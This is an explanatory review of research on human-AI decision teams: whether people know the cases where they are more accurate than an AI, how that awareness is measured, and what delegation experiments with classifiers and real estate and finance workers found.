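# Complementarity awareness in human-AI teams: whether people learn where they add value beyond an AI system, and what performance feedback teaches them

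## What it means to add value beyond an AI system

Doctors, judges and loan officers now often see an AI system's prediction when they make decisions. The person and the AI each get some cases right that the other gets wrong, so together they could be more accurate than either alone. Whether they are depends a good deal on the person, who usually makes the final decision and has to judge in each case whether to use their own answer or the AI's.

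Whether the person adds value depends on what the team is compared with. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where a person with AI help does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a person is right on 60% of cases, an AI on 80%, and the person using the AI on 70%. The AI has helped the person, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

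Much of the literature uses the term "complementarity" for synergy. The measure goes back to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which called it "complementary team performance", and Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) still define complementarity this way in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it formally as the team having a lower error, on a set of cases with known answers, than either the person or the AI alone. They also point out that a poor judge and a poor AI can achieve complementarity by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone. And nobody can calculate it until the correct answers are known, so it can't guide the person while they are making a decision.

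The person then has to rely on what they already know about themselves and the AI. "Complementarity awareness" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for knowing in which cases one's own judgment is more accurate than the AI's and in which it is less accurate. Most of the evidence appears under other names. Research on metaknowledge covers whether people can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. Research on trust calibration and appropriate reliance covers whether people follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Papers on synergy mostly report the team's final accuracy. Full awareness requires comparing the person with the AI, which some trust research tries to do. For example, *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared the person's likelihood of being correct with the AI's.

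What the person needs to know also depends on how the work is arranged. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes routing, where either the person or the AI handles each case, from collaboration through communication. In routing, the person delegates a case to the AI without first seeing its answer. The common form of communication is the advice setting, where the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed used this setting. A person who delegates can rely only on the case and their own sense of its difficulty, while a person in the advice setting also learns whether the AI agrees with them.

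### A worked example

Suppose that cases come in two types, A and B, in equal numbers, and that the person can tell them apart.

| Case type | Share of cases | Human right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| All cases | 100% | 70% | 75% |

A case type here is a group of cases that a person can recognise and on which each party's accuracy is roughly constant. The human has the comparative advantage on type A and the AI has it on type B, meaning simply that each is more likely to be right there. (Economists use the term differently: in trade theory a party can have a comparative advantage while being worse at everything.)

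If the person takes every A case and the AI every B case, joint accuracy is half of 90% plus half of 80%, or 85%. A person who knows only that the AI averages 75% and they average 70% would reasonably give every case to the AI, for an accuracy of 75%. A person who has the pattern backwards, keeping B and handing over A, gets 60%, which is worse than either party alone. If the person sends each case to the better party with probability q, joint accuracy is 60% plus q times 25 percentage points, so the person must sort cases correctly more than 60% of the time for the team to beat the AI alone.

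The general formula for the possible gain is

E[max(h(x), a(x))] − max(E[h(x)], E[a(x)])

where h(x) and a(x) are the accuracies of the human and the AI on case type x, and E is the average over all cases. The left-hand term is the accuracy from giving every type to whoever is better at it, and the right-hand term is the accuracy of the better party working alone. In the example that is 85% minus 75%, or 10 percentage points.

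When the AI is better on average, the formula reduces to the person's margin on the types of case where they are ahead, multiplied by how common those types are. Here, a 20-point margin on half the cases gives a possible gain of 10 points. How far behind the person is on other types doesn't affect the result. If their accuracy on type B fell from 50% to 10%, their average would fall to 50%, but the possible gain would still be 10 points. People can therefore be much worse than an AI overall and still have something to add, provided they know where they are ahead.

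Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when such a gain can exist. They divide cases into "regimes", which are like case types except that nobody needs to be able to recognise them, and assume that the team's error in each regime lies between the human's and the AI's. Complementarity is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other in every regime, or if the person gives the AI the same weight in every regime, however well chosen that weight is. The two parties need not have opposite strengths, though. Both can make more errors on blurred images than on sharp ones and still complement each other, as long as blur increases one party's errors considerably more than the other's.

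The formula covers only the gain from assigning whole types. If the two parties' errors within each type are independent, at least one party is right on 97% of A cases and 90% of B cases, or 93.5% overall. Someone who could tell whose answer to trust on each case could reach that figure. Knowing the types takes less skill and is probably more realistic to expect of people.

### Existence, recognition and action

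Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, set out three conditions that a human-AI pair must meet before delegation can beat the better party working alone. Complementary abilities must exist, the party who delegates must recognise them, and that party must act on this knowledge. Complementarity awareness is the second condition. The other two matter here mainly because a team can fail on either of them even when the person knows their own abilities well.

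People do not always have value to add beyond an AI system. In *Who Should I Trust*, teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone, but only by about 3 to 4%. *Who Should I Trust* attributes the small gain to how few cases only one of the two could handle. Rastogi and colleagues complain that many experiments give untrained crowdworkers tasks that need expertise, where there was little reason to expect them to contribute anything. When a team fails to achieve complementarity in such a study, we learn little about whether people know where they add value.

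Fügener and colleagues argue that the most important ability for recognizing where one adds value is judging one's own competence. Under their rule, which requires no knowledge of the AI, people handle a case themselves if they are certain of the answer and delegate it if they are not. Delegating a case they would have got wrong cannot make the result worse. But an uncertain person may still be right more often than the AI. Someone who is right on 60% of the cases they find doubtful loses accuracy by passing them to an AI that is right on 50%. The rule also fails if people misjudge when they know the answer, as Fügener and colleagues found in their own delegation experiments.

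Even when a person and an AI both report their confidence accurately, combining their judgments may not help. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. They prove that every such rule will do worse than the least accurate party in some setting, unless it effectively always defers to the same party.

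An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A person and an AI each answer with either 80% or 60% confidence. On half the cases, both are 80% confident, they agree, and both are right. On the other half, they disagree, with one at 80% and the other at 60%. Each is the more confident one equally often, and the more confident answer is right only 40% of the time. Both parties are calibrated, and each is right on 75% of all cases, yet deferring to whoever is more confident gives 70%. The team also needs to know how often a confident answer is right when the other party disagrees, which it can learn only from a record of both parties' answers and the correct ones. Deferring to the more confident party is safe only when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated answer given at 100% confidence is always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide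 and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an exact test of the action condition for yes-or-no decisions in the advice setting. The test assumes that the person never abandons an answer the AI agrees with. The team then achieves complementarity if and only if the person is right more often than wrong both when overriding the AI and when giving way to it. If the AI is more accurate than the person on average, meeting the override requirement is enough.

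They applied the test to data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, then saw an AI's answer, then decided. Three of the seven showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right. In one of these four, 12 radiologists judged knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right on 76% of readings, the AI on 80%, and the two together on 77%. The radiologists stuck to a correct answer against a wrong AI 202 times, and to a wrong answer against a correct AI 238 times.

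Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes human correction. We might instead read the counts as showing that the radiologists corrected the AI often enough, but in the wrong cases. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times, so most of the damage came from under-reliance, or rejecting the AI when it was right.

### Where complementary abilities come from

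*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences between human and AI errors to two sources. The first is that people and models may have different information. For example, a physician can talk to the patient, while a diagnostic model has only the scan. The second is that their capabilities differ, so they process even the same information differently and fail on different cases.

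They also distinguish the potential for complementarity from how much of it a team realises. In their example, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, a person gets 15 wrong, and 5 of those cases are ones they both get wrong. If the team always picked the correct answer when either had it, it would make only 5 errors, compared with the AI's 13. It could avoid those 5 only by reaching answers that neither had reached alone.

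In the first of two experiments, 101 people estimated the listing prices of 15 houses, with advice from a random forest (a standard statistical learning method) that had the address, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. The model alone was off by $163,080 on average. Without the photograph, people were off by $251,282 on their own and $160,095 with the model, which was not significantly better than the model alone. With the photograph, they were off by $200,510 on their own and $148,009 with the model, a significant improvement on the model alone. The photograph increased the potential gain from choosing the better of the human and model estimates for each house, and raised the share of that gain that people captured from 34% to 45%.

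The image experiment varied capability instead. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted pictures with help from one of two versions of DenseNet161, an image-recognition network. Both versions were wrong on 27% of the pictures, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary version, to do well on pictures that people find hard. People alone were wrong on about 30%. Teams were wrong on 24.7% with the ordinary version and 14.6% with the complementary one. Average accuracy was practically the same in the two groups, for both the people and the networks, so the improvement came from the difference in which pictures the network got wrong.

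The share of the available gain that people captured also rose, from 58% to 89%. This may be because people easily spot a wrong label on a picture they find easy. If so, the complementary network made recognition simpler as well as more rewarding. Recognition was still imperfect with that network, and cases where the team was wrong although the AI had been right lowered accuracy by a net 10 points or so.

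### How often teams beat their better member

Results like these are not typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the combination. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

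On average, the combination beat both the human and the AI, by 0.46, where the human alone was better than the AI alone, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They cite experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

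This is a hypothesis about awareness, but arithmetic alone could produce part of the reversal. Rearranging a condition proved by Donahue and colleagues shows that the team's gain over a stronger AI equals a term for how well the person's reliance tracks the difference in errors, minus the average gap between the person and the AI multiplied by the weight the person gives their own judgment. This product grows as the AI improves. In the A/B example, a person who keeps half the cases at random loses 2.5 points against the AI. If the AI's average were 90%, the same person would lose 10 points. Two people with equal skill at sorting cases can therefore differ in whether their team beats the AI alone, depending on which AI they work with.

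Results also vary so widely across studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular application. There was a loss of 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options, and a gain of 0.19 when the task was to create something, though the gain was not statistically significant.

Most of the AI in those experiments predates the current generation, but the pattern has held up so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second estimate uses only the 171 effect sizes that included a test of the AI by itself, and it shrinks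 to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled separate parts of the task, although this is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

We can't tell from either meta-analysis which of the three conditions failed, because both use the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team. The participants may have had nothing to add, or they may not have known where they could add something. They also had little chance to find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which people saw the correct answer after each case, and that those studies tended to report higher synergy.

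## How to measure whether people know where they add value

To measure complementarity awareness, researchers need to know what the person believes and does, as well as how accurate the team is. No single measure covers the whole comparison between the person and the AI.

### Beliefs and confidence

The most direct method is to ask people how often they expect to be right on each type of case, and how often they expect the AI to be right. In the A/B example, the person is right on 90% of A cases and 50% of B cases, and the AI on 70% and 80%, so there are four estimates to compare with actual accuracy. Knowing who is more accurate on each type matters more than getting the exact numbers right. Someone who guesses 75% for themselves and 60% for the AI on type A, and 65% and 70% on type B, is wrong by at least 10 points every time but would still assign every case correctly.

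Such questions work only if the researcher divides the cases into categories that people recognise, and people may not act on the beliefs they report. Studies also tend to collect less information than these questions would provide. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared people's predicted scores on a six-question test with their actual scores. Those who had worked without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they predicted, on average, but a predicted total doesn't show whether they knew which questions they would get right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the accuracy of those answers, which measures their beliefs about the AI but not about themselves.

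Another approach is to ask for a confidence rating with every answer and check the ratings against accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, who tested ways of training people's confidence, used the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The calculation sorts a person's N answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin B_m, it takes the absolute difference between the average confidence, conf(B_m), and the share of answers that were right, acc(B_m). It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers, |B_m|.

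A person can have a low calibration error without knowing where they add value. Suppose P and Q both have the accuracies in the A/B example, and all they know about the AI is that it is right on 75% of cases overall. P is 70% confident on every case and right on 70% of them, so P's calibration error is zero. Because 70% is less than 75%, P delegates every case to the AI, and joint accuracy is 75%. Q is 85% confident on type A, which is 5 points too low, and 60% confident on type B, which is 10 points too high, so Q's calibration error is 7.5 points. But Q keeps the A cases and delegates the B cases, and joint accuracy is 85%.

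Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain this difference formally in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, where the stated probability for each group must match the average within that group. The weakest form puts all cases in a single group, as P does. They prove that an algorithm that assigns cases to a human or an AI, and is calibrated for its own groups, makes the fewest possible errors if and only if those groups are fine enough to pick out the cases where the human is better. P and Q face the same problem as that algorithm. Q's confidence is somewhat wrong in both groups, but the decision only requires it to be on the correct side of 75%, and it is in both.

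Calibration error is also hard to estimate for one person. Berger and colleagues found a median of 30 trials in the experiments they recoded. If 30 answers were split into five bins of six, a perfectly calibrated person's accuracy in the 70% bin would differ from 70% by about 15 percentage points, on average, by chance alone.

P lacks discrimination, which is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. P scores 0.50, no better than chance, and Q scores about 0.74.

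As *The future of metacognition research* explains, general overconfidence or underconfidence does not affect this index. That helps isolate one ability, but the level of confidence matters when someone decides whether to delegate. Suppose a third person, R, distinguishes the two types as Q does but is 95% confident on A and 85% on B. R sees no reason to use an AI that is right 75% of the time.

| Person | Confidence on A | Confidence on B | Calibration error | AUC | Cases kept | Joint accuracy |
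|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 | None | 75% |
| Q | 85% | 60% | 7.5 points | 0.74 | A only | 85% |
| R | 95% | 85% | 20 points | 0.74 | All | 70% |

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between calibration and discrimination for the confidence that AI systems report. Poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, while a score with no discrimination doesn't help the user tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

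AUC also depends on how accurate people are at the task, so two groups can score differently even if they are equally good at judging their own answers. Psychologists have developed many alternatives, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examines 17 measures. One of them, the M-ratio, divides the sensitivity implied by a person's confidence ratings by their sensitivity on the task itself. But *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that even this ratio depends somewhat on accuracy and has poor test-retest reliability at the usual number of trials. AUC also cannot be calculated for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong, which is more likely on a short test. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, this excluded 303 of 704 participants.

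More importantly, calibration and discrimination of one's own answers don't involve the AI. Suppose Q works with a different AI that is right on 95% of A cases and 40% of B cases. It averages 67.5%, so Q still keeps A and delegates B. Joint accuracy is now 65%, which is worse than either of them working alone. Q still knows which cases are hard, so Q's self-knowledge is the same as before, but Q doesn't know that the AI is even less accurate than Q on those cases.

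### Delegation and reliance

Where people delegate cases to the AI, researchers can also measure their behavior. They can group the cases by how often people get them right unaided, then plot the share of each group that people delegate. In the A/B example, Q delegates none of the easier cases and all of the harder ones, while P delegates every case.

A steeper line suggests that people respond to difficulty, but joint accuracy also depends on the line's height. If a person keeps a share *a* of the A cases and a share *b* of the B cases, joint accuracy in percent is 75 + 10*a* − 15*b*. Keeping all the A cases and half the B cases gives 77.5%, while keeping half the A cases and no B cases gives 80%, although the slope is the same.

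If the AI struggles with the same cases as the human, as Q's second AI did, it would also be better to plot against the difference between human and AI accuracy than against human difficulty. But researchers can group cases only by features they have recorded. Nalisnick and colleagues show that an algorithm assigning cases will generally fall short of the best assignment if the human uses information the algorithm can't observe. Researchers have the same problem, since a doctor who keeps some apparently routine cases may have learned something from the patient that wasn't recorded. People may also keep a case for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as enjoying the work or expecting to be blamed for a mistake.

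When people get advice from an AI, researchers usually measure over-reliance, which is how often people follow the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is how often they reject its advice when it is right. These rates can mislead, because someone who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake before seeing its answer. Stricter measures count only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

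*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. For the 12 radiologists reading knee scans, the counts in Campagner and colleagues work out to 91% relative self-reliance and 16% relative AI reliance.

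People can also meet a common definition of appropriate reliance without achieving complementarity. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 120 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 90 of them. If the person follows the AI on 60 of those 90 and overrules it on 20 of the other 30, they meet both conditions. They are right on 80 cases, but the AI alone would have been right on 90.

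People also reject correct advice. In one of the clinical studies, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians who were initially wrong rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The team still achieved complementarity, with 84% accuracy compared with 83% for the clinicians alone and 80% for the AI.

### What people could have achieved

Counting outcomes treats close calls and obvious ones alike. Rejecting an AI that has a 51% chance of being right, when one's own chance is 49%, does little harm, but it counts the same as rejecting one that is almost certainly right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer, and then chooses between the two answers. Their method uses four scores:

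- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always using whichever party is better on average.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of a rational decision-maker who knows how likely each party is to be right, given everything they see.
- B is the score that participants actually achieve.
- Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who, when the two answers differ, follows the AI exactly as often as the participants do.

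The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of the available gain.

The same calculation works for the A/B example if we count delegating a case as following the AI. The baseline is 75% and the benchmark is 85%. Someone who keeps a random half of the cases uses the AI as often as they should, so their reliance loss is zero. But they get only 72.5%, so their discrimination loss is 12.5 points, or 125% of the 10 points available. P, who delegates everything because P can't tell the types apart, has a reliance loss of 100% but no discrimination loss. This is because someone who always follows the AI makes no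 choices between cases that could count as discrimination loss. The two losses describe a pattern of choices, so we can't tell from them what the person failed to know.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Telling participants the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them heatmaps of the words behind its predictions, but reliance loss was similar.

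Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the law school admission questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where teams did beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

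The apparent size of these losses depends on how well researchers can estimate the benchmark. When each case is a unique text, they may have no repeated cases from which to learn the probabilities, so the main analysis treats the observed outcomes as if a rational decision-maker could have predicted them. In the A/B example, this would raise the benchmark from 85% to 93.5% if the two parties' errors were independent within each type, and some bad luck would count as bad judgment. The researchers also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, which supported the same conclusions.

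It is also unfair to judge participants against a benchmark they could not reach. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this is common. They hold that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a rational person with the same information could have worked out the best decision. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions.

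One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and see a confidence score for each prediction, but the researchers don't tell them how common delays are or whether each flight was late. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out when to follow this AI, so the researchers can't conclude that people who followed its wrong predictions were biased.

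This objection matters for complementarity awareness because participants who never learn how accurate the AI is on different types of case, and never see the correct answers, can judge where they outperform it only from what they already knew. The typical experiment that Berger and colleagues recoded had a single session, no practice trials and no outcome feedback. Poor delegation in such an experiment may show only that participants lacked information.

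Hullman and colleagues note that people can lose accuracy in four ways even when they have enough information. They may start with wrong beliefs (prior loss), misread what they see (receiver loss), draw the wrong conclusion from it (updating loss), or choose badly given what they believe (optimization loss). Someone who wrongly thinks the AI is weak on type B cases has a prior loss, and someone who doesn't notice that a case is type B has a receiver loss. Someone with an optimization loss may know whether they or the AI is better and still choose the wrong one.

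The standard is strict, since people often lack this information outside the laboratory too, and researchers may reasonably want to know what people believe without it. Hullman and colleagues accept studies that describe those beliefs, as well as comparisons between experimental conditions. They object only when researchers also claim that people decided badly.

### Complementarity as a yardstick

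Ferrario and colleagues question whether complementarity is the right target. It is a relative measure that nobody can calculate in advance, and they argue that it also has little theory behind it, ignores goals other than accuracy, and takes no account of how large a gain is or what resources it takes. A team may become more accurate overall but get worse for one group of patients. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner works with a reliable voice-recognition tool. Her input improves accuracy only slightly and delays investigations and court hearings.

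Complementarity is also impossible if the AI makes no errors, as they point out. A person who defers to such an AI, knowing that they have nothing to add, is doing the right thing. They have complete complementarity awareness, but their team would fail any test of complementarity.

Their remedy is to treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. They base this on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Other evidence includes whether the task and data meet the standards of the field, and whether the organisation trains its users, monitors errors and keeps track of updates. They provide a checklist for reporting all this, and two measures of the gain:

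gross gain = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_team

net gain = gross gain − λc

L is the average error of the human, the AI or the team, c is the extra time or other resources that working together takes, and λ is the improvement that an institution requires per unit of c. In the A/B example, the gross gain is 10 points. If working together took two extra minutes per case and a hospital required 6 points of accuracy per minute, the net gain would be −2 points, and the hospital would do better to use the AI alone.

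The choice of λ can determine the result, so Ferrario and colleagues ask researchers to report and justify it. Net gain is a sensible way to decide whether a team is worth having, but it can't show whether people know where they outperform the AI, and neither can joint accuracy.

### Repeated use of the same AI

People's knowledge of an AI may change as they use it, so averaging over a whole experiment can hide learning. Berger and colleagues identified 10 papers with outcome feedback, but only three examined how people's use of the AI changed across trials. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour. They define four effects that a trial should estimate. Each effect compares outcomes on the same case (number t) after two different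 histories.

| Effect | History | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every case up to and including t | No AI on any case |
| Immediate | AI for the first time on case t | No AI on any case |
| Habituation | AI on every case up to and including t | AI for the first time on case t |
| Skilling | AI on every case before t, but not on t | No AI on any case |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If an AI lowers accuracy by 3 points when people first use it, and habituation adds 8 points, the global effect is a gain of 5 points. This pattern suggests that people have learned to use the AI, and that they should practise before using it on real cases. If the AI helps at first but habituation reduces the benefit, people may be relying on it too much or starting to ignore it. The effects can't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users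 as well. A negative skilling effect means that people are worse at working without the AI than they would be if they had never used it.

Many trials randomly decide, for each case, whether the person sees the AI's recommendation. If people adapt to the AI, this design can misestimate its effect, because everyone sees the recommendations on only some cases. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for people who gradually learn when to follow an AI. If this learning would add 10 points of accuracy with constant use, a long trial that shows the AI on a random half of cases underestimates the effect of constant use by 5 points.

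They propose randomising people instead of cases, in what they call a stepped double wedge design. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it partway through, and some stop partway through. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many participants. In their simulations of gradual learning of this size, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when there were about 260 or more decision-makers.

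A positive habituation effect doesn't prove that people have learned where they add value, since they may just have got used to the interface. To tell which, researchers would need to repeat the belief questions, or measure delegation by case type, at several points during the trial. The method also assumes that the AI's behaviour doesn't change during the trial. Large language models can change their behaviour as they learn about a user's preferences and goals, so what people learn early on may stop being true.

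## What people know about their own accuracy

People who delegate cases to an AI have to decide largely on how likely they are to be right themselves. Perfect knowledge of this would be enough. Suppose a person keeps exactly the cases they would get right and delegates all the others. Then

joint accuracy = h + (1 − h) × r

where h is the person's own accuracy and r is the AI's accuracy on the cases the person would get wrong. The result can't be lower than h or than the AI's overall accuracy, since the team is right on every case that at least one of them gets right.

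People keep some cases that only the AI would have got right, and delegate some that only they would have got right.

### Delegating images to a classifier

In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues ran an experiment with 449 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels for each. Some worked alone, while others could delegate any image to GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition network. Those who could delegate knew the network's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. They earned five cents for each correct answer, including the network's, and got no feedback during the task.

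The researchers also simulated the reverse arrangement, in which the network passes images to a person, using answers from another group who had classified every image themselves. The network gives each label a score that can be read as the probability that the label is right. When the top score for an image fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the researchers used the person's answer instead of the network's.

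| Arrangement | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| Human may delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% |
| AI passes uncertain images to a human | 146 | 87.0% |
| Best possible assignment | – | 89.9% |

People who could delegate images to the network did only slightly better than people working alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also did worse than the network by itself. When the network handed its uncertain images to people, the team gained 10 of the 12.9 points available. Only 3 of the 146 human-network pairs were less accurate than the network alone, so almost every participant could contribute something.

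The best possible assignment is the one people would have made if they had known exactly which images they would get right. Its accuracy implies that r was about 64%, since the network must have been right on 18.2 of the 28.3 images that the average person got wrong. The network was therefore less accurate on those images than overall, but it could still have corrected most of people's mistakes.

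The comparison between human and machine is a little unfair, because the network's scores come from training on many labelled images, while participants had no record of their own mistakes to learn from. Still, the network kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2021 with lower-resolution images, which cut its accuracy to 54%. People alone were right on 48% of images, and people who could delegate were right on 51%. Passing the network's uncertain images to a person, with the best cutoff, raised accuracy to about 63%. People who could delegate handed over only 7.6% of the images, although people working alone got about half of all the images wrong.

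In the 2018 experiment, people delegated the easiest images less often than the others. But among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people could classify alone, difficulty made almost no difference to how often people delegated. In the fitted trend, the delegation rate was about 17% for an image that only 20% of people could classify alone and about 19% for one that 65% could.

### Poor self-knowledge or reluctance

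People may have delegated badly because they misjudged their own ability, didn't know a good rule for delegating, or didn't want to use the AI. To find out which, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to keep only the images they rated 4, and enforced this rule for the remaining participants by automatically delegating every image with a lower rating.

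| Condition | People | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Delegation more than doubled, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points. Only the improvement from enforcing the rule was statistically significant, and neither group did significantly better than the network's 77.0%.

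The certainty ratings carried some information about accuracy. In the group that was free to delegate, people were right on 87% of the images they kept and rated 4, compared with 68% at a rating of 3, 52% at 2 and 43% at 1. Going by the accuracies in the first experiment, someone who delegated a random third of the images would have been right on about 73.5%. The participants' sense of difficulty therefore added 3 or 4 percentage points when they used the rule, whereas perfect self-knowledge would have added about 16.

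The ratings helped so little because they tracked difficulty only on the easier images. In the group that was free to delegate, average certainty rose from about 2.9 on images that 70% of people could classify alone to about 3.9 on images that everyone could. On harder images it stayed at about 2.8, whether 20% or 60% of people could classify the image. Some of these images may have been misleading as well as hard, such as a dog that looks like a different breed and so attracts confident wrong answers. These figures are also averages, and a participant who knew a lot about dogs may have judged their own chances better than they suggest.

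The ratings also help distinguish poor self-knowledge from reluctance to use the AI. Reluctant people would keep images even when they said they were unsure, whereas people with poor self-knowledge would delegate the images they were unsure about but be unsure about the wrong ones. The participants mostly fit the second description. All three groups delegated more often when they were less certain, and those who learned the rule delegated about as much voluntarily as others did when they were required to.

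People showed some signs of reluctance to delegate. Those who were free to choose kept many images they had doubts about. When a low certainty rating triggered automatic delegation, average certainty on the hard images was about 0.4 points higher, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some people may have exaggerated their certainty to keep control. But even with automatic delegation, accuracy was more than 12 points below what perfect self-knowledge would have achieved. Delegation also did not improve in a later experiment that showed people the correct answer after each image.

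### Professionals

Mechanical Turk workers are not experts at classifying photographs, but people can also misjudge their accuracy in their own line of work. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German real estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments. For each apartment, the agents chose whether to use their own prediction or an AI's, without seeing the AI's first. They expected to come within 10% of the listing price 54% of the time, but did so only 11% of the time. Agents may rarely have had to meet a 10% margin, which could explain part of this gap. They delegated 41% of the apartments to the AI.

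A second experiment, in April 2025, tested whether confidence varied with difficulty by asking 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. People in an earlier test had been right 80% of the time on one set of these loans and 46% of the time on the rest. The workers' average confidence was nearly the same for both sets, at 70% on the easier loans and 67.5% on the harder ones.

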